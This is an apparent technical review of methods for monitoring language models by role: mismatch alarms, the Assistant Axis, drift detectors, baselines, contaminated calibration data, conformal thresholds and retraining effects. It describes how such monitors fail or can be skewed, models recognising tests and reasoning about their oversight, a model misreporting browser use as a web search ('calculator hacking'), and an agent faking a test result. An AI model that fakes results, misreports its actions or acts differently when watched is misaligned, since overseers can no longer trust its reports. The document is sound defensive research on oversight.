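The researchers compared three levels of detail for describing a query. The coarsest recorded the type of command and the number of tables and columns. The middle one recorded which tables the query used and how many columns of each, and the finest recorded which columns it used. In artificial data where every role used about the same number of columns from different tables, the coarsest description worked poorly because it made the roles look alike.

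On real queries from four applications, all three did about equally well, with detection rates of 82% to 85%. Between 96.1% and 97.7% of alarms were correct. A separate table in the paper gives miss rates of 2% to 3.4% and false-alarm rates of 15% to 18%, which contradicts those figures, since a detector that missed only 2% of intruders would catch 98%. The two columns are probably swapped. If the test had equal numbers of normal and intruder queries, an 82% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would make

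0.82 / (0.82 + 0.02) = 97.6%

of alarms correct, as the paper reports, and the other two results match in the same way. But intruders are rarer than that in practice. If one query in a thousand came from an intruder, only about 4% of alarms would be correct even at the best of the three results.

The test was also narrow. The researchers created intruder queries by changing the role label on normal queries, so every intruder behaved exactly like a normal member of another role. Their motivating example is harder to detect, because it involves a hospital clerk who normally looks up patients' billing addresses but then retrieves all of them at once. That query might still look more like a clerk's than anyone else's, in which case the system would raise no alarm.

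### Adding a limit for each identity

Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*, combined a mismatch alarm with a limit on how far behavior may depart from its own profile. The system monitors programs, files and network connections on a computer. Each has a claimed identity, such as a program's name. A neural network turns its recorded activity into a list of numbers z, after training that places examples of the same identity close together. For each identity c, the system computes the average μ_c of harmless examples and the smallest radius R_c that contains a chosen share of them. A share of 98% worked best. The system raises an alarm if

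‖z − μ_c‖ > R_c, or the nearest average belongs to a different identity.

The distance limit can catch abnormal behavior that resembles nothing else. Every radius excludes the same share of harmless examples, so each role effectively has the same false-alarm rate. The mismatch test also gives an analyst an explanation. If a program claims to be the web server nginx but behaves like the file-search tool find, the alarm can include both names.

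In seven sets of computer logs with staged attacks, this stage of the system caught between 3.5% and 60% of the malicious items and flagged less than 1% of the harmless ones. But there were so many harmless items that at most 1.4% of alarms were correct in any set. In the set with the best detection rate, it caught 71 of 118 malicious items and raised 6,574 false alarms. One rival caught 115 but raised 394,906 false alarms, and another caught 8 and raised none.

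Most of the false alarms came from programs that behave alike. For example, mv, which moves files, and sleep, which only waits, make nearly identical requests to the operating system. An operator of a language model would have the same problem with two roles that involve similar work, and might have to merge them or ignore mismatches between them.

Yan and colleagues also warn against giving the network too much descriptive detail, because it could infer an identity from names and file paths instead of behavior. Similarly, a role classifier for language models could infer the assigned role from a system prompt at the start of the transcript. It would then predict that role almost every time and rarely find a mismatch, so the operator should first remove any text that states the role.

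In a second stage, language-model agents review the alarms and can look up the normal behavior of the identity involved and of others that behave similarly. When the researchers removed both kinds of lookup, the agents kept treating ordinary irregularities as attacks, and the investigation never finished. Reviewers of alarms about a language model may likewise need examples of how it normally behaves in the role it is playing.

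Neither the database study nor *ProvAgent* tested the roles of a language model. A program called nginx should always act as a web server, but a language model can legitimately change roles within a session. *ProvAgent* also relies on logs that an attacker can't alter and on an initial period without attacks. Roles may also be harder to predict for language models. The classifier in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* was right only about a third of the time, so a mismatch alarm based on it would go off for about two thirds of normal texts. Whole sessions contain more evidence than single posts, and a coding agent is easier to tell from a tutor than most of those 43 personas were from one another, but role prediction still needs testing to show whether it is accurate enough.

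### The Assistant Axis

Activations offer another way to check for a mismatch. *The Assistant Axis* measured how far the internal states of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) were from their usual Assistant persona. The researchers chose 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each with a language model's help. They asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, for 1,200 responses per role, and collected another 1,200 from the model as its usual self. A language model judged whether each response fully adopted the role, partly adopted it or ignored it.

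The researchers averaged the activations in the middle layer of the network over the responses that adopted each role. They defined the axis as

v = (average for the usual Assistant) − (average over fully adopted roles)

A response's position on the axis is the projection of its activations h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the Assistant end, while ghosts, bards and leviathans lie far from it. The axis was close to the direction in which the roles varied most.

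The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three models showed this pattern with each of the three language models that played the user. The researchers call this movement persona drift, and Anthropic suggests monitoring the axis to detect it.

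The latest user message had the most influence on the model's position on the axis, though the word "drift" may suggest a slow accumulation. A statistical summary of that message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. A reading on the axis therefore partly reflects the input, and a user can shift it without modifying the network.

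The model's distance from the Assistant in the first turn also moderately predicted its rate of harmful answers in the second. The researchers combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Responses at the Assistant end rarely led to harmful answers, but distant ones varied widely in how often they did. Prompts to play an angel and a demon put the model at similar distances, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

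A single axis can't identify the role because it measures how far the model is from the Assistant but not in which direction. In the study, it took 4 to 19 dimensions to explain 70% of the variation among roles, and even the full set of role dimensions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat.

A monitor could still use the axis with a separate normal range for each role. A position far from the Assistant would be suspicious for a support agent and unremarkable for a ghost in a story. The study instead used a single limit for an intervention called activation capping. If the position falls below a limit τ, the method moves it back:

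h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The researchers set the limit τ at the 25th percentile of positions across default Assistant and role-play responses combined. Almost all of these responses were role-play, with up to 330,000 per model compared with 1,200 from the default Assistant, so a different selection of roles could have produced a different limit.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to elicit them. It didn't lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but none of these tests measured fiction writing. In one example, the capped model still played a broker of inside information but steered the user toward legal alternatives. This is good behavior for an assistant, but it could make a villain's dialogue in a story less convincing.

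### What an activation reading may be measuring

Choosing the baseline from a model's activations has the same weakness as choosing it from behavior. If a support agent begins to enact a kidnapper, its activations will probably resemble those of a model playing a kidnapper, and the monitor will compare the session with fiction instead of customer support. Activations are better used to raise an alarm when they don't match the role assigned in the configuration.

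Even then, a classifier can be accurate for the wrong reason. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish three kinds of reasoning from a model's activations. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained all of that accuracy, and the model didn't reason differently across the tasks. A probe trained on coding and fiction sessions might similarly learn to recognize blocks of code. It would then miss a coding agent that had adopted a malicious persona but kept writing code.

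*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* avoided this problem by placing identical passages of web text under each speaker marker, so that only the marker differed. An operator could similarly ask the same questions in every role, as *The Assistant Axis* did. This controls for topic, though the answers may still differ in style. *Many Are My Names* built an axis similar to the one in *The Assistant Axis* and found signs that a model partly uses the same internal machinery to separate the Assistant from a role-play persona and from a story. A reading far from the Assistant could therefore mean that the model is narrating rather than that it has taken on a character.

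### Drift in real coding sessions

The finding that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant came from short, simulated conversations and may not hold in longer ones. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on records of real coding sessions. They copied a session up to some point, asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. They compared the answer with the one the same model gave after meaningless text of the same length. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

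In one session of 9,643 agent steps, the score fell by at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. The change usually appeared early and persisted instead of growing steadily. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary didn't reliably undo it. In later tests, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly changed.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. Five judges disagreed even about whether the average score across all 57 sessions in the collection rose or fell. Simple counts that don't need a judge, such as how often an answer hedged or named a favorite, did show a change. But Ding and colleagues measured the manner of the answers and don't claim that the underlying persona changed. A change in manner, such as naming Python as a favorite language, doesn't necessarily mean that a coding agent has become less safe.

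The two studies can both be right because they used different conversations and different measures. A coding agent's answers late in a session may differ from those in a fresh chat even when the agent isn't misbehaving, so a monitor that compares the two could raise false alarms.

### Detecting drift from text alone

Most businesses that use a commercial model can't read its activations. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) is a drift detector for coding agents that needs only text, but the text it scores is the user's request rather than the agent's behavior. It compares each request with sentences that describe good practice, such as checking that a deployed site really works, and with sentences that describe known mistakes. The score is

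drift(q) = score⁺(q) − score⁻(q)

where q is the request and each term is its weighted average similarity to the three closest sentences of that kind. A low score triggers a warning, which the software adds to the agent's context.

The wording of the sentences had a large effect. With general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the detector had an AUC of 0.51 on 100 requests written for the test. Rewriting the maxims as descriptions of concrete tasks raised the AUC to 0.79, and a better text-comparison model raised it to 0.84. The highest figure, 0.92, came after Wang added sentences based on requests the detector had misclassified in the same test, so it overstates how well the detector would do on new requests. The paper's abstract reports an AUC of 0.83 on requests from real sessions, but the body describes those results as still to come.

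The user's request is evidence of which role the model is in, since user messages predicted much of a model's position on the Assistant Axis. But a detector that reads only requests would miss an agent that fakes a test result after an ordinary request. Wang acknowledges that activations can reveal drift when the request looks innocent, and suggests using both requests and activations where possible. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches experimentally.

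Wang's experience also shows why a monitor needs to know who wrote its input. In the developer's own sessions, an estimated 80% of false warnings came from automatic notifications that the detector had mistaken for user requests, and a filter for their standard markers removed them. The tool also has separate sets of sentences for legal, medical and financial roles, and chooses among them by the project's folder or an explicit setting. But software engineers wrote those sets without expert review, and Wang reports no detection results for them.

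## Building a baseline for each role

After a monitor identifies a session's role, it needs a baseline, which is a record of how the model normally behaves in that role. An operator can build one by sorting past sessions by the role in their configuration, running the model in each role on trusted inputs, or searching unlabeled logs for groups of similar sessions. With any of these methods, misbehavior can get into the baseline, and some roles may have too few sessions. Retraining the model can also make a baseline out of date.

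### Sorting logs by recorded role

When the configuration names the role, the operator only has to group past sessions by that label to build a baseline. The main advantage is that the baseline reflects real customers and real tools. Storing the model version, system prompt and available tools with each session helps, because a change in any of them can change what is normal.

Sorting sessions by role works badly for new or rare roles. If a company handles 10,000 sessions a day, a role that accounts for 0.1% of them has only ten a day. Some of the sorted sessions may also contain misbehavior that nobody noticed.

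### Running the model on trusted inputs

An operator who can't wait for traffic can choose a set of inputs and run the model on them in each role, as *The Assistant Axis* did. This works before a release and keeps attackers' messages out of the baseline. But the model can misbehave even on harmless inputs, so someone still has to check the outputs.

Test inputs that differ from real ones also put the threshold in the wrong place. In the two-role example, normal support scores average 0 and the 1% threshold is 2.33. If unusually polite test questions lower the average to −0.5, the operator will set the threshold at 1.83, and 3.4% of normal sessions with real customers will trigger an alarm. If unusually harsh questions raise the average to 0.5, the threshold will be 2.83, and the detection rate will fall from 75% to 57%.

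A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. While doing the tasks, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of runs on misalignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

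*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two causes of such differences: the task and the environment, which includes simulated users and tool responses. A task may make the model suspect a test. If real users assign the same task, the model will also be suspicious in deployment, so the test is still representative. Suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment will not arise in deployment.

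Williams and colleagues avoid most of these cues by starting from real conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. They tested this on ChatGPT traffic from several GPT-5 releases, with 20 categories of misbehavior. The predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

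The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked.

Agents are harder to simulate because their behavior depends on what their tools return. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tool results for OpenAI's internal coding agents. A second model compared real and simulated endings of the same session. At first, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulator could consult the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

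An operator could build a role's baseline the same way, using the openings of conversations from that role's own logs. This use is untested, because Williams and colleagues didn't sort their data by role and their main experiments left out business and API traffic. A new role has no logs, so the operator can start with invented inputs and reset the threshold after collecting enough real sessions.

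### Clustering inputs when there are no labels

If the logs don't record roles, an operator can group sessions by what users ask for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A language model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating the task. The system turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups the embeddings with k-means. This method starts with k centers, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest center and moves each center to the average of its embeddings.

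On 19,476 invented chats from known categories, Clio was 94% accurate, compared with 5% for guessing. Some of the groups it found in real traffic are clearly roles, such as Dungeon Master in a tabletop adventure. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

But different roles can involve the same task. A tutor and a coding agent may both fix a student's program, though they should behave differently. To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few users or conversations, so a rare role would get no baseline. An operator who adapts the method for monitoring should leave the model's replies out of the summaries so that misbehavior can't affect the grouping.

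### Fitting a mixture

Clustering with k-means puts each session in exactly one group. A mixture model instead estimates the probability that a session belongs to each group, along with each group's share πₖ and distribution p(x | k). The usual method is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named in 1977. For bell-shaped groups and a single feature x, it works as follows:

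1. Guess each group's share πₖ, average μₖ and standard deviation σₖ.
2. In the expectation step, compute the probability that session i belongs to group k: rᵢₖ = πₖ p(xᵢ | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(xᵢ | j).
3. In the maximization step, use these probabilities as weights to update the guesses: πₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖ / n, μₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖ xᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢₖ, and σₖ² = Σᵢ rᵢₖ (xᵢ − μₖ)² / Σᵢ rᵢₖ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

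For example, suppose two groups have equal shares, standard deviations of 1 and starting averages of 0 and 4. A session with a value of 1 has a 98% probability of belonging to the lower group, so it counts almost entirely toward that group's new average. A session with a value of 2 counts half toward each group's average.

Each round of expectation-maximization (EM) never lowers the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so operators run it from several starting points. They also set a minimum standard deviation, because otherwise a group could shrink onto a single session and appear to fit perfectly.

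Like any other guess based on behavior, a mixture fitted to behavior can go wrong, because the expectation step can assign a hostile support session to the fiction group. If the operator allows a third group and such sessions are common enough, EM may put them in a separate group, and they will then count as normal. The features xᵢ should therefore describe the inputs, as with clustering.

### Choosing the number of roles

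Adding groups always lets a mixture fit the data at least as well, so an operator needs some way to decide when to stop. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

where p is the number of fitted quantities, n is the number of sessions and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. The operator chooses the number of groups with the lowest BIC. Each group has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its extra quantities.

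The number of groups that a mixture model finds in the scores may be a poor guide to how many roles the language model plays. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied a Bayesian method that assigns a probability to each possible number of groups. They proved that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number goes to zero as data accumulate. For example, if one role's scores are slightly lopsided, a mixture of symmetric bell curves will eventually use several curves to describe that role. In data on gene activity, the estimated number kept rising as the researchers added observations. If the analyst sets a maximum, the method typically ends up choosing it.

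BIC approximates this kind of comparison, so it probably has the same problem. A more practical test is to compare the 1% thresholds of two candidate groups on new sessions. If the thresholds differ a lot, the groups need separate baselines, even if the business calls both "customer support".

### When several decompositions fit equally well

Even with unlimited data, a mixture may not determine the roles that produced it. In the two-role example, if an analyst counts half of the fiction sessions as support, the support group grows from 90% to 95% of the traffic, and about one in nineteen of its sessions is really fiction. The overall mixture is unchanged, but the 1% threshold for support rises from 2.33 to 4.88, and the monitor catches 3% of misbehaving support sessions instead of 75%.

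Statisticians call a mixture identifiable if only one decomposition fits it. Restricting the shape of the groups can make a mixture identifiable. If every role must be a single bell curve, the altered version of support is not allowed, because it has two peaks. Cai and colleagues list several families of distributions for which earlier researchers proved that the decomposition is unique, including bell curves in any number of dimensions. But they also show that if the assumed shape is slightly wrong, the estimated number of groups is unreliable.

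Another solution is to collect several sessions that are known to share a role, even if nobody knows which role it is. For example, if each business uses the model for only one job, all sessions from its account share a role. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that 2m − 1 independent sessions per account are enough to identify any mixture of m roles, whatever the shapes of their distributions, and that 2m − 2 sessions are not always enough.

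A case with two roles shows where the number comes from. Suppose the monitor records only whether a session contains a threat. The three unknowns are the threat rate in each role and the share of accounts that have the first role. With one session per account, the operator learns only the overall threat rate. With three, the operator also learns how often zero, one, two or three of an account's sessions contain a threat, which is enough to solve for the unknowns. With m roles there are m threat rates and m − 1 independent shares, or 2m − 1 unknowns.

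For 30 roles the general result requires 59 sessions per account, but the number is often much lower. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) notes that three are enough if the roles' distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others (negative weights allowed). These theorems describe what an operator could learn from an unlimited number of accounts. They don't establish how many accounts a good estimate requires, so recording the role in the first place is much easier.

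### Misbehavior in the baseline

If a baseline is built from unchecked sessions, some misbehavior will be counted as normal. Suppose 2% of the sessions in the support baseline contain misbehavior and have scores distributed as N(3,1). The operator still sets the threshold so that 1% of the baseline exceeds it, but most of that 1% consists of misbehaving sessions. The threshold rises from 2.33 to about 3.1, and the detection rate falls from 75% to about 45%.

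| Misbehavior in the baseline | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.09% | 45% |
| 5% | 3.84 | 0.006% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.28 | under 0.001% | 10% |

Better scores can't fully solve this. If a share ε of the baseline is misbehavior, the threshold for a false-alarm rate α satisfies

εD + (1 − ε)F = α

where D and F are the true detection and false-alarm rates. The detection rate is therefore at most α/ε, or 50% when α is 1% and ε is 2%. The operator may not notice, because the only visible symptom is that the monitor raises fewer false alarms than expected.

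Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a general version. If the baseline has n₀ normal and n₁ misbehaving sessions, the true false-alarm rate is at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − G)

where G is the expected share of those misbehaving sessions that score no higher than the threshold. With 9,800 normal sessions, 200 misbehaving ones and G = 0.545, the limit is 0.09%, which matches the table. Their experiments on nine datasets also produced fewer false alarms than the target.

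If a role's baseline includes low-scoring sessions that don't belong to the role, the false-alarm rate rises. For example, if a fifth of the "support" sessions are automatic connection tests with scores near the minimum, a threshold set to flag 1% of the baseline will flag 1.25% of real support sessions.

Deleting the highest-scoring sessions to reduce contamination also removes normal sessions. If the operator correctly guesses that 2% of the support baseline is misbehavior and deletes the top 2%, the threshold falls to 2.19 and the false-alarm rate is 1.4%. If the operator guesses 5% and deletes the top 5%, the false-alarm rate is 4.2%.

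Bashari and colleagues recommend that people review the highest-scoring sessions and delete only the misbehaving ones. In a support baseline of 10,000 sessions, reviewing the top 300 would find about 158 of the 200 misbehaving ones. The other 42 score too low to affect the threshold, which returns to 2.33. Reviewing 3% of the baseline therefore restores nearly all of the lost detection. But this works only if reviewers recognize the misbehavior, and it misses any practice the score doesn't rank as unusual.

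### How many sessions a threshold needs

So far the examples have assumed that normal scores follow a known bell curve. Conformal p-values avoid this assumption by comparing a new session directly with the calibration set for its role. If the set has n sessions with scores sᵢ, the p-value of a new session with score s is

p = (1 + number of sᵢ that are at least s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α. If the new session is normal and comes from the same distribution as the calibration sessions, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α, whatever the shape of that distribution.

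With n baseline sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% threshold needs at least 99 sessions. With 50, the p-value could never fall below about 2%, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. With exactly 99, it raises an alarm only when a new session scores higher than all of them.

This guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, while an operator has only one for each role. The true false-alarm rate for a set of 99 exceeds 3% if none of its sessions fall in the top 3% of normal scores. The probability of that is

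0.97⁹⁹ = 0.049

or about one in twenty. A company with 50 roles and 99 calibration sessions for each should expect two or three of the roles to have a false-alarm rate above 3%. Bad luck in the other direction is just as common. About one time in twenty, the highest of the 99 scores is above 3.28, and the monitor catches less than 39% of misbehaving support sessions.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the full distribution of the true false-alarm rate. For a baseline of n sessions, a target rate of α and scores without ties, it is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. The true rate's typical relative error is about 1/√(nα). For a 1% target, that is roughly 100% with 99 sessions, 32% with 999 and 10% with 9,999. Even with 999 sessions, the true rate has about a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

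An operator who needs more certainty can make the rule stricter, and Bates and colleagues give general methods for this. A simple one is to collect scores from 299 sessions and flag only scores above all of them. The true false-alarm rate is then at most 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This raises the threshold, which lowers the detection rate. In the support example, the rate is typically 57%, compared with 71% when the threshold is the highest of 99 scores.

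These calculations assume that the calibration sessions are independent. If 99 sessions come from three customers, or from slight variations on one test question, they provide much less information than 99 independent sessions would.

### Sharing data between roles

An operator with many small roles can combine those whose scores behave alike. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to do this for image recognition, where a system lists the possible labels for a picture. A single threshold for all labels was supposed to leave out the correct label 10% of the time. It came close over 50,000 pictures, but left out "water jug" for 49% of water jugs and "flamingo" for under 1% of flamingos.

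"Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes" describes each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile, and uses k-means to group classes with similar quantiles. It then computes one threshold for each group from data that wasn't used for the grouping. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this usually worked better than a single threshold for all classes or a separate one for each class.

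Classes with too little data to group get the pooled threshold, which in a monitor would bring back masking. Operators should know which roles this affects, because the method gives those roles no separate protection.

Partial pooling is a more gradual approach, which draws a small role's estimate toward the average of all roles. The estimated average score for role k is

μ̂ₖ = wₖ x̄ₖ + (1 − wₖ) μ̄, with wₖ = nₖ / (nₖ + σ²/τ²)

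Here x̄ₖ is the average of the role's nₖ sessions and μ̄ is the average over all roles. The variance σ² measures how much sessions differ within a role, and τ² measures how much the roles' true averages differ. The role's own data get more weight when the role has more sessions or when roles differ more.

For example, suppose the averages of a company's support roles are centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and sessions within each role have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio σ²/τ² is then 4. If the first four sessions of a new support role average 1, their weight is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. The weight is this low because four sessions can easily average 1 by chance. After 36 sessions the weight is 0.9, so the estimate depends mostly on the role's own data.

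Pooling brings masking back when a role with few sessions has a lower average than the roles it is pooled with. Suppose instead that the existing roles are all kinds of fiction, with averages around 3 and the same two standard deviations, and the company adds its first support role. If the first four support sessions average 0, partial pooling raises the estimate to 1.5 and the 1% threshold to 3.83. The monitor then catches 20% of misbehaving support sessions, compared with 64% when the role has 36 sessions and 71% when it has 99.

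The formula assumes that the new role resembles the others, which is not true here. The operator can avoid the problem by pooling each role only with similar ones, such as a support role with other support roles. If no similar role exists, it is safer to review the new role's sessions by hand until the role has its own baseline.

### What retraining does to personas

Retraining can make even a large, clean baseline wrong. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models and two Qwen models on insecure code, and fine-tuned a control version of each on secure code. Every version played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each persona, it answered each of 30 questions about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

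GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning also made the same persona less consistent when it answered a question repeatedly. Consistency, measured as the inverse of the average standard deviation across repetitions, fell by an average of 60% with secure code and 75% with insecure code. Secure code mostly shifted repeated answers by one point, while insecure code more often shifted them by two or more.

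The control result matters most for baselines, because a 60% fall in consistency means the standard deviation is 2.5 times as large. If a monitor's scores for normal support sessions became 2.5 times as spread out, the old threshold of 2.33 would flag about 18% of those sessions. The effect on a real role would probably be smaller, because Costa and Vicente measured variation in repeated answers to one question, with little randomness in the model's output, while a role's baseline already includes variation between customers and topics.

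Costa and Vicente attribute the changes to persona-model collapse, a decline in the model's ability to represent personas and keep them distinct. Harmful training may cause this collapse as well as make the Assistant more malicious. They found no clear loss on a test of general knowledge, which counts against a broad loss of ability. But the coherence of open-ended answers from the control version of one Qwen model fell from 98.8 to 45.6 on a 100-point scale, so some of the instability may come from more general damage to the model.

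They also examined that Qwen model's activations just before it answered as each of 1,000 personas. After training on insecure code, the differences between personas in the last layer were concentrated in fewer directions. The effective number of directions fell 10.5% from the original, about seven percentage points more than in the control. Averaged over all layers, the insecure-code and control models differed by only half a point.

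A preliminary study posted on an online forum found the opposite pattern. Its researchers compared open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before and after narrow fine-tuning, using 48 to 200 roles per family. They averaged each model's activations while it played each role and measured how far the averages moved. The effective number of directions rose in every fine-tuned model, including controls that had not become misaligned.

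The two results may be compatible. The forum study averaged activations over the text the model wrote in the role, while Costa and Vicente measured them before the model wrote anything. The models and training data also differed. It is still unclear whether fine-tuning generally moves personas closer together or further apart.

The forum study also found that a single shift, shared by all roles, accounted for most of the movement. But in the more misaligned models, the Assistant moved farther than the other roles, so a correction measured in a few common roles and applied to every baseline would fit the Assistant poorly. The researchers propose that fine-tuning can make every role worse (a within-role deviation) or can lead the model to choose a bad role more often (a role-choice deviation). Their evidence for both is tentative, because most families had too few fine-tuned models for a meaningful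 statistical test.

### Keeping a baseline current

Other experiments tested whether monitors still work after a model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple classifiers on models' activations and left them unchanged while updating the models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm to the classifiers, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable, especially those that detected private information. Duan recommends rechecking such monitors after any fine-tuning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for a small Qwen model, where fine-tuning on refusals lowered standard classifiers' AUC by roughly 8 to 10 points.

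A business that rents a model may not know when to do this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5, two months apart and under the same model name, between which the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider changing how it delivers a model and replacing the model itself. Because nothing in an old audit result shows that it has expired, as that paper points out, a business can't tell from a stored threshold whether it is still valid either.

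Traffic changes too, and Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehavior rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though system prompt updates during a deployment may explain part of this. Checking on a fixed schedule is therefore safer than checking only when the provider announces a new model.

One easy check is to rerun the same trusted inputs in each role. With 300 inputs and a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator should expect about three alarms. The chance of eight or more is only about 1% at that rate, but about 98% if the rate has risen to 5%. If normal scores have fallen, the threshold is now too high, but the operator can't tell this from the number of alarms. The operator should therefore also compare the average and spread of the scores with those from the previous run.

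## Rare and gradual deviations across many sessions

Some misbehavior is too slight to show in any one session. A support agent might recommend the more expensive plan slightly more often than customers' needs justify, though each recommendation would be defensible on its own. Only a large set of sessions can reveal the pattern. But a statistic computed over all sessions also changes when the mix of roles changes, and a few dozen deviating sessions can have little effect on it when there are thousands of normal ones.

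### A pooled rate that falls while every role gets worse

Suppose a model has two roles and an operator counts the sessions that contain a bad action.

| | Share of sessions, before | Share of sessions, after | Bad-action rate, before | Bad-action rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role A | 80% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Role B | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| All sessions | 100% | 100% | 1.08% | 0.78% |

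The model behaves worse in both roles, yet the pooled rate falls by more than a quarter because traffic moved away from the riskier role. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The operator can split the change into two parts. Let πₖ and rₖ be role k's share and rate before the change, π′ₖ and r′ₖ the same quantities afterward, and let a bar mark the average of the two. Then

change in pooled rate = Σₖ (π′ₖ − πₖ) r̄ₖ + Σₖ π̄ₖ (r′ₖ − rₖ)

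The first sum comes from changed role shares and equals −0.535 percentage points. The second comes from changed behavior within roles and equals +0.235 points. Together they give the observed fall of 0.30 points. The split depends on the weights, but the behavior part is positive with either the old shares (+0.28 points) or the new ones (+0.19 points).

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One cause was the training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. The overall rate dropped when OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, but the drop came from removing Nerdy's share of responses and was no evidence that the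 habit had weakened elsewhere. GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, then mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

### Forty deviating sessions in ten thousand

Even when each role's share of sessions stays fixed, an average can miss a deviation that affects only a few sessions. Suppose an operator gives each of 10,000 sessions a within-role score that follows N(0,1) when the model behaves as expected. (P-values calibrated within roles can be converted to this scale.) The model deviates in 40 of the sessions, and their scores follow N(2.5,1).

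About 62 normal sessions also score above 2.5, so a score typical of a deviating session doesn't prove that the session deviated. The 40 deviating sessions raise the overall average by only 0.01, which is no more than its standard error. The operator could instead test the largest score. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 3.5% for the whole set, the operator would have to set the alarm threshold at 4.49, and the test would detect the deviation 62% of the time.

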